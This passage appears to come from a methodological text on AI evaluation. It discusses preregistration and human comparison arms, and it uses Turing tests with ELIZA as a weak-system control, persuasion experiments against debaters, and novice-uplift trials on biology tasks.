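The data did not support the other two predictions, that GPT-4 would do better than GPT-3.5 (p = 0.62) and that interrogators who said they knew more about how language models work would be better at identifying them (p = 0.87). Without a registration, the researchers could easily have left these predictions out or claimed afterwards that they had expected these results. The second result is only weak evidence against the idea that learning about AI protects people from being deceived by it, because participants rated their own knowledge on a four-point scale and nobody was randomly assigned to learn more.

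In an exploratory analysis, Jones and Bergen found that older interrogators were less accurate (p = 0.025). They examined at least four characteristics, including age, gender, education and how often people used chatbots. Four independent tests at the 5% significance level carry a 19% risk of at least one false positive, so the age effect needs a new confirmatory test.

Registration did not prevent the paper from reporting two different p-values for the comparison of GPT-4 with chance, 0.482 in one place and 0.424 in another. The second fits 54 passes in 100 games. Neither is close to significance, so the conclusion stands. Only checking the numbers or the code can catch such mistakes, which are common. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research that found nontrivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles in fields that require authors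 to share data and code.

### Does registration change what researchers find?

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones.

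Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers could have chosen the primary outcome after seeing the results, almost half of these trials could have reported a success, not far from the earlier rate.

This is suggestive, but every registered trial is also more recent, so the comparison can't separate registration from anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out tougher comparisons in later trials as one possible explanation, since about 60% of the trials used a placebo in both periods. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help, and they say their study can't show that registration caused the decline.

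In psychology, some journals offer *registered reports*, in which reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. This 52-point difference combines several effects, because registered reports limit researchers' freedom in the analysis and also ensure that negative results get published, and researchers may prefer the format for ideas they doubt.

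Preregistration without this kind of review seems to do less. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 preregistered psychology studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. About two thirds of the results were positive in both groups. The researchers concluded that preregistration "did not appear to prevent P hacking", which means adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result. But their data do not rule out a moderate benefit. If 68% of results are positive without preregistration, the 99% confidence interval for the share with it runs from roughly 55% to 79%.

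A larger comparison in sports science did find a difference. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, looked at 2,006 papers published in 2024. The results fully supported the hypothesis in 61 of 134 preregistered papers (46%) and 608 of 1,072 others (57%). In both studies, researchers chose whether to preregister, so the more careful ones may have been more likely to do so.

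The largest differences appear where someone other than the researchers was involved in the plan. Reviewers assess a registered report before the study begins, and the heart institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials. This fits the idea that a plan has more effect when an outsider checks it, although none of these comparisons was randomized.

### Plans that nobody checks

Ordinary preregistration has a modest effect partly because researchers often depart from their plans without saying so. Bennett and colleagues found that in 93 of the 134 preregistered sports papers, the registration either contained no hypothesis or contained one that differed from the published hypothesis.

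Medicine has similar problems despite its longer experience with preregistration. Cristea, Naudet and colleagues, in *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, examined a random sample of 130 trials published in 2024. Researchers had registered only 69 in advance, and in 24 of those, the published primary outcome differed substantively from the registered one. They had registered another 27 too late to give readers much protection.

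More detailed forms help with only part of this. *Restriction of Researcher Degrees of Freedom Through the Psychological Research Preregistration-Quantitative Template* (2026) compared 103 plans written on an extensive psychology template with 52 on a more general one. Plans on the extensive template left less room for later choices, and peer-reviewed plans left even less. Yet 14 of the 19 articles that resulted from such plans contained undeclared deviations. A vague plan has the opposite problem, since almost any study will comply with it. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024), covering 300 studies, found that plans often lacked the methodological detail someone else would need to carry them out.

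Most deviations are probably not attempts to deceive. Peter Clayson, who found that papers on brain recordings matched only about 60% of what researchers had registered, told The Transmitter's *Null and noteworthy* that busy researchers may not bother to report small changes they think won't affect the result. But readers can't judge whether a change was harmless if they don't know about it.

Bennett and colleagues' own study shows how to handle a deviation. They had planned to compare four tiers of journals but found too few papers in the lowest tier, so they merged the bottom two. They explained the change and published the planned analysis as a supplement. They also reported that their first prediction had failed, because they expected 15% to 25% of papers to be preregistered and found 10%.

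Readers can compare a preregistered paper with its registration. Checking the date, primary outcome, sample size and exclusions takes a few minutes and reveals many of the important changes from the original plan.

### The critics' case

Some critics think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. Aba Szollosi and colleagues argued in *Is preregistration worthwhile?* (2020) that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the theory and the prediction. If a theory is so loose that it could have predicted the opposite result, confirming the prediction is weak evidence for the theory, even if the researchers registered the prediction. They also saw little reason to expect that preregistering would lead researchers to better theories or measures.

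Preregistration doesn't ensure that an experiment measures the right outcome. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes a sound estimate of an effect on a badly chosen outcome, in any trial, as "a credible answer to the wrong question". The Turing test is a good example. Turing proposed it as a way of approaching the question of whether machines can think, but in the 2024 experiment with GPT-4, 43% of the reasons that interrogators gave for their verdicts concerned linguistic style, such as spelling and tone, and only 10% concerned knowledge or reasoning. Preregistration makes the 54% pass rate more trustworthy as a measure of how often people took GPT-4 for a human, but not as a measure of intelligence.

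Defenders of preregistration can accept that a trustworthy result on a poor measure is of limited use. Preregistration was designed to address untrustworthy results, which aren't useful even when the measure is good. There is also some evidence that preregistered studies are better planned. In the comparison by van den Akker and colleagues, they had an average of 960 participants, against 537 in the others. A registered prediction can also expose a weak theory. Jones and Bergen expected the more capable model to seem more human, and the result for GPT-3.5 suggests that capability mattered less in a five-minute chat than they thought.

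Vaccaro also answers several objections specific to AI experiments. The economist John Horton and colleagues doubt that preregistration is worthwhile when an experiment with a language model takes half a minute and costs a dollar. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes selective reporting a worse problem, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions and report one. Experiments with human interrogators are better protected, since every extra game requires another paid participant. But researchers can still reanalyze the finished data for free, and they can tune a prompt cheaply on AI judges before any person sees it.

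Preregistration is still useful when researchers publish their code, as many in machine learning already do. Published code lets others repeat the reported analysis, but it doesn't show whether the researchers tried and discarded nine other prompts first.

A dishonest researcher can also run the study first, register the version that worked, and then run it again or pretend to. Vaccaro's template has fields for researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and to confirm that data collection has not begun. Both statements depend on the researcher's honesty, but lying on a public record is riskier than saying nothing. Testing the chosen prompt on new participants is a better safeguard, because a prompt that did best by luck will usually do worse the second time.

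The choice of any single prompt to register is somewhat arbitrary, and a result for one prompt may not hold for another. To address this, researchers can register a set of prompts and a rule for combining the results. If the company had planned to report the average of its ten prompts, that average would have been based on 500 games and would have fallen within about four points of the true 40% in 95% of such experiments.

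### Preregistration in machine learning

Preregistration remains unusual in machine learning. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that the field's publication venues do not require it, and argues that they should. In figures Bennett and colleagues collected from other fields, 43% of studies in four leading psychology journals were preregistered, as were 40% of randomized trials in 15 economics journals, but only 1.3% of 156 epidemiological studies that used a large Norwegian data set. Comparable counts for machine learning are hard to find.

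Part of the reason is that much of machine learning is building things by trial and error, and nobody can list in advance every setting they will adjust. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests that researchers could instead register their procedure for choosing the settings. By then, major machine-learning conferences had hosted several workshops that accepted only preregistered work.

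In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) drew up preregistration questions for different kinds of study in natural language processing and argued for registered reports. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out that people who debate preregistration often don't specify whether anyone would review the plans. Evidence from psychology suggests that such review matters a good deal. More recently, Carro, Burnell and colleagues have proposed Prep-eval, a protocol for preregistering and reporting AI evaluations of all kinds.

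Preregistration is more common in experiments with human participants than in the rest of the field, perhaps because many of the people who run them trained in psychology or medicine. Bean and colleagues preregistered their medical trial, and Temtsin and colleagues preregistered their Turing test. A 2025 laboratory trial of AI help for novices in biology was also preregistered, with forecasts of the result collected in advance. For experiments on AI agents, Vaccaro wants conferences and journals to encourage or require preregistration, or at least to ask authors whether they preregistered and, if not, why.

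## What does a human comparison condition add?

A registered plan can commit researchers to a comparison with people, but they still have to decide which people to test and what those people will do. Suppose researchers ask a language model 100 questions about income tax, and it answers 70 correctly. Accountants working without AI answer 60 correctly. Members of the public answer 30 correctly with a search engine, and 50 if they can also consult the model. These scores allow three comparisons, each supporting a different claim.

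| Comparison | Scores | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The model against accountants in its place | 70 and 60 | The model answers these questions better than the accountants do |
| The public with the model against the public without it | 50 and 30 | Access to the model raises the public's score by 20 points |
| The model alone against the public using it | 70 and 50 | People get less out of the model than it could give them |

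These are easy to mix up. Subtracting the public's 30 from the model's 70 gives an apparent benefit of 40 points, twice the real uplift. The model's lead over accountants also doesn't show that accountants would improve by using it, since they might reject its correct answers or accept its mistakes. Testing that would require another arm in which accountants have access to the model.

The two comparisons also differ because researchers can randomly assign members of the public to have the model or not, but can't randomly assign anyone to be an accountant. The 20 points are therefore an effect of access, while a different set of accountants might have scored 50 or 75. Paskov and colleagues distinguish a *control*, the comparison group used within a study to identify the effect of the AI, from a *baseline*, a reference point that helps readers judge the size of a result. Here, the public without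 the model is the control and the accountants are a baseline.

### When people don't score 100%

Without a human score, readers tend to compare an AI's score with perfection. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 Turing test, GPT-4 passed as human 54% of the time and real people only 67% of the time, so the right benchmark for GPT-4 was 67% rather than 100%.

The human pass rate is also an estimate. With about 100 conversations in the human arm, the 95% confidence interval around 67% is roughly 57% to 76%. A team that tests its chatbot in 1,000 conversations and its human witnesses in 30 will have a precise estimate of the chatbot's pass rate but still be unsure whether the chatbot does as well as a person.

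Medical diagnosis has correct answers, but a score can be just as hard to interpret without a human score to compare it with. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose, debate and check diagnoses. Microsoft's researchers published their evaluation of it in *Science* in October 2026. The system and a group of physicians worked through simulated cases step by step, deciding what to ask and which tests to order before giving a diagnosis.

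According to the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), MAI-DxO solved 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians solved 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet search. On cases from US emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The comparison shows that MAI-DxO's 83% on the journal cases, which might look mediocre on an ordinary exam, was more than twice what physicians scored even with reference materials.

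Access to reference materials made a large difference to the AI's reported advantage. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* describes an earlier version of the evaluation, in which 21 American and British generalists had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. They solved 19.9% of the cases and the AI solved 85%, and Microsoft announced a fourfold advantage. In the 2026 figures, the AI's advantage over physicians with reference materials is 2.3-fold (83 / 36). This comparison is more relevant to practice, because doctors can look things up when a case puzzles them.

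Even this comparison may favor the system. The Korean report cites an objection from the news site TechCrunch that the physicians were internists and generalists, while hospitals give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. The results support the claim that MAI-DxO diagnoses these cases better than a generalist working alone with references, but not that it outperforms the people who would normally handle the hardest ones.

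They also don't show how well a doctor would do with MAI-DxO's help. Bean and colleagues found that a model's score when tested alone was a poor predictor of its users' scores. Doctors are better placed than the public to judge a diagnosis, but they can still overrule a correct one. Microsoft has started a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

### AI against debate champions and canvassers

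Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, also gave people the same task as the AI, but made more effort to find skilled persuaders. They ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a policy position on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader who argued for it, and rated it again. Software randomly assigned each participant either a human persuader or one of several leading models, and nobody told the participant which. Other participants chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened without persuasion.

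Participants were randomly assigned to persuaders, so the differences between persuaders are causal effects on the participants, even though nobody can be randomly assigned to be a debate champion. AI shifted opinions by about 13 points more than the neutral chat did. The table gives the same comparison with the neutral chat for five groups of human persuaders.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
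|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

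All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. If Hackenburg and colleagues had compared AI only with random online workers, they would have reported a lead of 8.2 points, nearly twice its lead over the debaters. AI was more persuasive than both groups, but the size of its lead depended on which humans took part.

The coached debaters were people who had already lost to the AI. The tool let them practice against it, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). The table shows the AI's lead falling from 4.6 to 4.1 points, but this understates the change because the 4.6 figure comes from an analysis that pools three experiments.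 The lead fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points when each comparison uses only the AI conversations from the same experiment.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. In the first experiment, debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The researchers therefore added an arm in which the AI had to write about as briefly and slowly as a debater. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). The limited AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37.

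The unrestricted AI is the right one for predicting what a political campaign could achieve with a chatbot, because a campaign would have no reason to slow it down. The restricted AI shows whether AI argues better than an expert when both write the same amount, and it seems to argue about equally well.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between the AI and the canvassers (11.3 to 18.1) is much more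 certain.

The human arm also helped when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations about policy. AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, so a smaller share of the human effect survived. Without the human arm, the drop in AI's effect might have suggested that AI persuasion is unusually shallow.

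### Novices, experts and models on biology questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in making all three comparisons. The researchers gave people with little biology training eight sets of difficult questions and computer-based (*in silico*) tasks relevant to biological weapons risk. In one condition, participants could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. In the other, they had the internet but no language models. The researchers also tested the models alone, and on four of the question sets they had scores from experts who worked without AI.

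The results on a test about working with human pathogens show how the scores fit together:

- Novices with only the internet scored 10.4%.
- Novices with models scored 41.3%.
- The models alone averaged 41.1%.
- Experts with only the internet scored 31.0%.

Access to the models raised novices' scores by 31 points, and the models scored about 10 points higher than experts. The novices added almost nothing to what the models could do alone. On a test of molecular biology methods, novices with models did clearly worse than the models alone, scoring 25.3% compared with 49.2%.

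Zhang and colleagues report that, overall, novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an *odds ratio*. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of getting it right divided by the probability of getting it wrong. Novices without models were right about 5% of the time, so their odds were 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which correspond to a probability of 0.219 / 1.219, or 18%. Accuracy was therefore about three and a half times as high with models as without. If the control rate is held at 5%, the ends of the interval correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27%.

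On most of the question sets, the best model working alone beat the novices who had help from models. Part of that gap may be luck, since picking the best of several models favors those that scored well by chance, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one on molecular biology. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, but those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher, perhaps because novices who can't tell a good answer from a bad one do better by copying.

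This affects how to interpret the uplift. The score of novices with models is the right figure for estimating what novices of 2025 would do with these models, but it is probably too low as an estimate of what someone who uses the models well could achieve.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, was the main exception. Novices with models scored 27.8% on it, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. The researchers suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. But they stopped collecting data on this test early because a few participants found the exact questions posted online, so some of the apparent benefit of adding a human may have come from those postings.

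On one long virology task, access to models made no detectable difference. Participants without models scored 58.2% and those with them 53.4%. The researchers gave every participant the scientific paper on which the task was based, so the control group didn't need a model to find the most useful source. They also left out part of the instructions by mistake, which makes the result harder to interpret.

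The design was weaker than that of a standard randomized trial. Forty-seven people with technical backgrounds did the coding tasks, each randomly assigned to one condition. The same ten people answered all the written questions, alternating between working with and without models in a fixed order. Alternating cancels out differences in ability because each person is compared with themselves, but the hundreds of answers reflect the habits of only ten people.

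### What makes the comparison fair?

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Under the standard, companies that use a human baseline should state who took part, how they recruited them, how well these people did, how the human test differed from the AI's, and what the testers did to get people's best performance. A company without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. Citing 2025 work on human baselines by Wei and colleagues, McCaslin and colleagues say that companies commonly fail to define how expert the humans were when they describe a model as scoring "above human average".

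*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three companies' model reports from spring 2025 with the standard and finds that many of the recommended details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports.

Comparisons between people and models can easily overlook effort. A person on a flat fee may try less hard on the five hundredth question than on the first, whereas a model does not tire. Hackenburg and colleagues paid debaters a bonus for each conversation, calculated as £15 multiplied by how persuasive they were relative to the AI. This came to about £8.50 per conversation, on top of hourly pay and prizes of up to £1,000. Most of the novices who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for correct answers. As the researchers point out, this gave them little reason to cheat. It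 also gave them less reason to try hard, though this was equally true of novices with and without access to models.

Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models outscored biology experts without them on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. On a virology test, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on the same kinds of question. A gap of 5.5 percentage points might shrink or vanish if the experts had as much time.

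Rules that keep a comparison controlled can also make it less fair to the human participants. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and prevented human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. They acknowledge that this may have slowed people who could otherwise have used prepared answers. Because speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's advantage, a professional with a file of ready-made paragraphs might have come closer to matching it. Having to type also put the canvassers at a disadvantage, since their job is to talk to people.

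Finally, a human arm needs enough people as well as enough answers. If persuaders differ in skill with a standard deviation of *τ*, and researchers test *k* of them, chance in who took part adds an error of

*τ* / √*k*

to the group's average, however many conversations each person holds. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated *τ* at only about 0.7 points across their groups in the first two experiments. For 19 canvassers, that would be an error of 0.7 / √19 = 0.16 points, which is negligible. If canvassers had differed by 5 points instead, the error would have been 1.15 points, and the confidence interval for their average effect would have been nearly twice as wide. Further conversations with the same 19 people would not have reduced that part of the error.

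Because an average can hide outstanding individuals, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each of the 275 people who took part as persuaders in the first two experiments. Coached debaters got separate estimates for before and after coaching, making 318 in total. The highest was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI. The method deliberately pulls extreme results toward the group's average, so the researchers repeated the analysis without this adjustment. Three of the 318 estimates were then significantly above the AI, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance if everyone were exactly as good as the AI.

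### Control groups that use AI anyway

An uplift trial depends on the control group working without the AI, which is hard to enforce. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with a drug trial, where control patients usually can't get the drug. Anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. Even participants who follow the rules may read an AI-generated summary at the top of their search results.

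Paskov and colleagues call this *contamination* and distinguish it from *spillover*, in which AI reaches the control group indirectly, for instance when a participant with a chatbot shares what it said with a friend in the other arm. Both usually make the arms more alike. If a share *c* of the control group uses AI and benefits from it as much as the AI group does, then

observed difference = (1 − *c*) × true difference

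Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task without AI and 30% succeed with it, a true difference of 20 points. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI, that group's success rate rises to 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30% = 15%. The observed difference then falls to 15 points, and the ratio of the two groups' success rates falls from 3 to 2. When AI makes people worse at a task, this contamination of the control group hides part of the harm.

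In a study of dangerous capabilities, understating an effect is more worrying than overstating it. Researchers in many fields are comfortable with errors that understate an effect, because they are then unlikely to claim too much. But a company that finds little uplift may release a model partly because of that result, when the uplift looked small because many people in the control group were also using AI.

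The most direct remedy is to block access to AI. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested giving participants laptops with restricted software or blocking AI sites on the network. Google's AI summaries need separate treatment, because blocking Google would also remove ordinary search. Zhang and colleagues told their control participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which shows only links.

Monitoring can catch people who get around a block, but only where the researchers can see. Zhang and colleagues logged every model request on their own platform but acknowledge that participants could have used models elsewhere. To prevent spillover, researchers can recruit people who are unlikely to know each other or schedule the two arms at different times. If the arms run weeks apart, though, anything that changes in between could affect the comparison.

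Interviewees also proposed an amnesty, in which researchers ask participants after the study whether they used AI and promise no penalty for admitting it. Researchers can then use the answers to estimate *c* and correct the result. In the example above, dividing the observed 15 points by 0.75 recovers the true 20. The correction will be too small if some people still don't admit using AI, and it assumes that rule-breakers gain as much from AI as everyone else.

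Removing the people who broke the rules, as some interviewees recommended, can introduce a new bias. If struggling participants are the ones who turn to a chatbot, removing them leaves an unusually able control group, and the uplift will look too small. It is safer to report the comparison with everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to, and to give the result without the rule-breakers as a secondary analysis.

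Whether AI summaries count as contamination depends on what researchers want to estimate. One interviewee noted that programmers already had autocomplete before AI coding assistants arrived, so even the older studies measured what an assistant added to existing tools. To estimate what language models as a whole add to the internet, researchers need to keep AI summaries out of the control arm. To estimate what a new model adds to the tools people already have, they should leave the summaries in, and arguably the free chatbots too. Researchers who need both estimates need two control arms.

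## What does a deliberately weak system add?

A control group that secretly uses AI can make two arms look more alike than they are. Careless interrogators in a Turing test have the same effect, because someone who answers at random judges people and machines to be human equally often. A finding of no difference is therefore informative only if the same experiment finds a difference where one surely exists. Researchers check this by adding a *weak-system control*, an arm with a system they know to be poor. This arm serves as a *manipulation check*, a test of whether the experiment can detect the kind of difference it is designed to find.

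### Assay sensitivity in drug trials

Medical researchers face this problem when they want to show that a new drug works as well as an established one. Suppose 60% of patients improve on the new drug and 62% on the standard one. Both drugs may have worked, or the patients may have recovered without help from either. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) calls a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from a weaker or useless one *assay sensitivity*. It is the US edition of ICH E10, a guideline written for drug regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States. The guideline is still current, according to the European regulator's page for it, EMA's *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials*.

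One solution is a trial with three arms: the new drug, the standard drug and a placebo, which is a dummy treatment that looks the same. If only 35% of patients improve on the placebo, the trial can evidently detect a working drug, and the similarity between 60% and 62% suggests that the new drug works about as well as the standard one. If 59% improve on the placebo, the trial provides no evidence that either drug worked. This can happen even with drugs that work. In depression, anxiety and seasonal allergies, for example, well-run trials often fail to show that a standard drug beats a placebo.

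FDA also points out that researchers who hope to find a difference have more reason to run a careful trial than those who hope to find none, because most mistakes hide differences. For example, a company that wants to show that its chatbot is indistinguishable from a person benefits from bored interrogators and a small sample.

In a Turing test, human witnesses serve as the standard drug and a poor chatbot as the placebo. Both arms are necessary because an interrogator who calls every witness a machine will catch the poor chatbot every time, and only the human arm reveals the problem. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 experiment, interrogators judged people to be human 67% of the time and ELIZA 22%, so they could tell some witnesses apart.

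The guideline sometimes lets researchers infer assay sensitivity from earlier trials of the same design, if they ran the new trial well. Turing test researchers can rely less on earlier trials, because people's ideas about chatbots change from year to year. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA in every round of their work.

### ELIZA and the ELIZA effect

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist, and Jones and Bergen used a modern version of it. The program searches each message for keywords, picks the one with the highest priority and fits the message into a template attached to that keyword. The message "I am unhappy" fits the template "I am …", so the program may reply "How long have you been unhappy?" If it finds no keyword, it replies with a stock phrase such as "Please go on." It has no information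 about what the words mean and keeps almost no record of the conversation.

People attributed understanding and feelings to the chatbot ELIZA, a tendency now called the *ELIZA effect*. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that ELIZA came to be seen as a candidate for the Turing test only by accident, and that its creator, Weizenbaum, objected. Critics then used its success against the test. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that ELIZA suggested simple rules and superficial tricks can produce behavior that looks intelligent, and that the test measures what people think of a machine rather than how intelligently it behaves.

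This history makes ELIZA a good control for a Turing test. If interrogators readily see a mind in anything that answers them, they should see one in ELIZA.

### What ELIZA's 22% rules out

Jones and Bergen included this check in their 2024 preregistration. GPT-4 would count as passing only if its pass rate was not significantly below 50% and ELIZA's was significantly below 50%. ELIZA's pass rate was 22%, with an interval from 15% to 31%, which met the second condition.

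The result also limits how many interrogators can have been guessing. If a share *g* of them guessed at random, they would pass ELIZA half the time, so its pass rate would be at least *g* / 2, even if everyone else always caught it. A rate of 22% therefore means that at most 44% of interrogators guessed. It also means that at most 22% would have accepted any witness as human. At the upper end of the interval, these limits rise to 62% and 31%.

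Even so, guessing could have hidden part of the gap between GPT-4 and people. If 44% of interrogators guessed in every arm, the pass rates among the others would be

(0.54 − 0.22) / 0.56 = 57% for GPT-4

(0.67 − 0.22) / 0.56 = 80% for people

Among interrogators who were trying, the gap between people and GPT-4 would then have been 23 points instead of the 13 that Jones and Bergen observed. This is the worst case, and the true share of guessers was probably much lower. Interrogators who judged GPT-4 to be human were 73% confident on average, which suggests they weren't guessing at random.

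ELIZA won 23% of its rounds in the three-party experiments, so interrogators can have guessed at random in at most 47% of them. Random guessing cannot explain the 73% win rate of GPT-4.5 with a persona, because it would have pulled that rate down toward 50%.

The weak-system control also helps interpret some of the language models' results. GPT-4o without a persona won 22% of its rounds, about the same as ELIZA. GPT-4o can write essays and computer programs, which ELIZA can't, but interrogators identified it about as easily. A very capable system can still be a weak control in a Turing test, because the test measures how human a system seems.

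The result for GPT-4.5 without a persona is less clear. Jones and Bergen found no significant lead over ELIZA in either population, but each comparison had only 60 to 76 games per system. In the two groups combined, GPT-4.5 won 50 of 141 games and ELIZA won 31 of 133, a lead of 12 percentage points (p of about 0.03 if every game is treated as independent). GPT-4.5 without a persona probably seemed somewhat more human than ELIZA, but each group alone was too small to show it. LLaMa without a persona beat ELIZA significantly among the Prolific workers (p = 0.016) but not among the undergraduates (p = 0.30).

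### What an easy check can miss

ELIZA is so easy to catch that catching it proves little about harder cases. In an experiment with 100 games per witness, an exact two-sided test at the 0.05 level finds a pass rate significantly below 50% if the witness passes 39 times or fewer. The chance of that depends heavily on the witness's true pass rate:

| True pass rate | Gap from 50% | Chance of detecting the gap |
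|---|---|---|
| 22% | 28 points | Over 99.9% |
| 30% | 20 points | 98% |
| 40% | 10 points | 46% |
| 45% | 5 points | 14% |

An experiment of this size will almost always pass the ELIZA check, which shows that it can detect large gaps. It could still miss a gap of 5 or 10 points, and it will usually fail to detect that interrogators can identify a chatbot slightly more than half the time.

The signs that identify ELIZA also differ from those that identify a language model. In 2024, interrogators who identified ELIZA mostly mentioned its unnatural responses and its failure to follow the conversation. In the other arms, interrogators who thought they were talking to a machine more often said that the witness was forcing a persona, was too informal or lacked personality. Someone who notices that a reply makes no sense may still be unable to notice that slang is slightly overdone.

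Some interrogators in the three-party experiments chose ELIZA as the human because it was a bad chatbot. One explained that "I don't think AI would be so rude," and another took ELIZA's replies for sarcasm. They reasoned that an AI would be polite and helpful, as current assistants are, and ELIZA was neither. Its 23% is a poor measure of the ELIZA effect, the tendency to see a mind in a simple program, because it also includes people who had a reasonable but mistaken idea of how machines talk.

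### Judges who only read the transcripts

*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* provides the clearest evidence that a judge can pass the ELIZA check and still fail at the main task. The researchers took 500 conversations from the 2023 website, half with human witnesses and half with machines, and had new judges read them. In a *displaced* Turing test, people judge the transcripts. Here they were 109 undergraduates, who each read 50. In an *inverted* Turing test, which Stuart Watt proposed in 1996, the judge is a machine, here GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

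The table shows how often different judges judged each kind of witness to be human. The first row covers all games on the original website.

| Judge | ELIZA | Best GPT-4 witness | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original interrogators | 22% | 50% | 66% |
| Undergraduates reading transcripts | 15% | 78% | 58% |
| GPT-4 reading transcripts | 0% | 71% | 35% |

GPT-3.5 also identified ELIZA every time. But over all 500 transcripts, GPT-4 was right 36% of the time and GPT-3.5 31%, both well below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human about twice as often as it judged real people to be human. If the researchers had used only ELIZA to check their judges, they would have concluded that both models were excellent at the task.

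The ELIZA result is more reassuring for the undergraduates. They identified ELIZA correctly 85% of the time, so most of them must have been reading the transcripts rather than skimming them for course credit, even though they were right only 49% of the time overall. They had trouble with the language models in particular, perhaps partly because a transcript doesn't show how long a reply took. The researchers caution that the original interrogators came from social media and the readers were students, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

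GPT-4's accuracy rose to 58% when the researchers showed it 50 transcripts in a row and kept its earlier verdicts in view, without telling it which were right. With only 50 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 72%. A statistical method that compares how predictable a witness's wording is with how predictable slightly altered versions of it are reached 69%. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same transcripts to choose the cutoff between human and machine.

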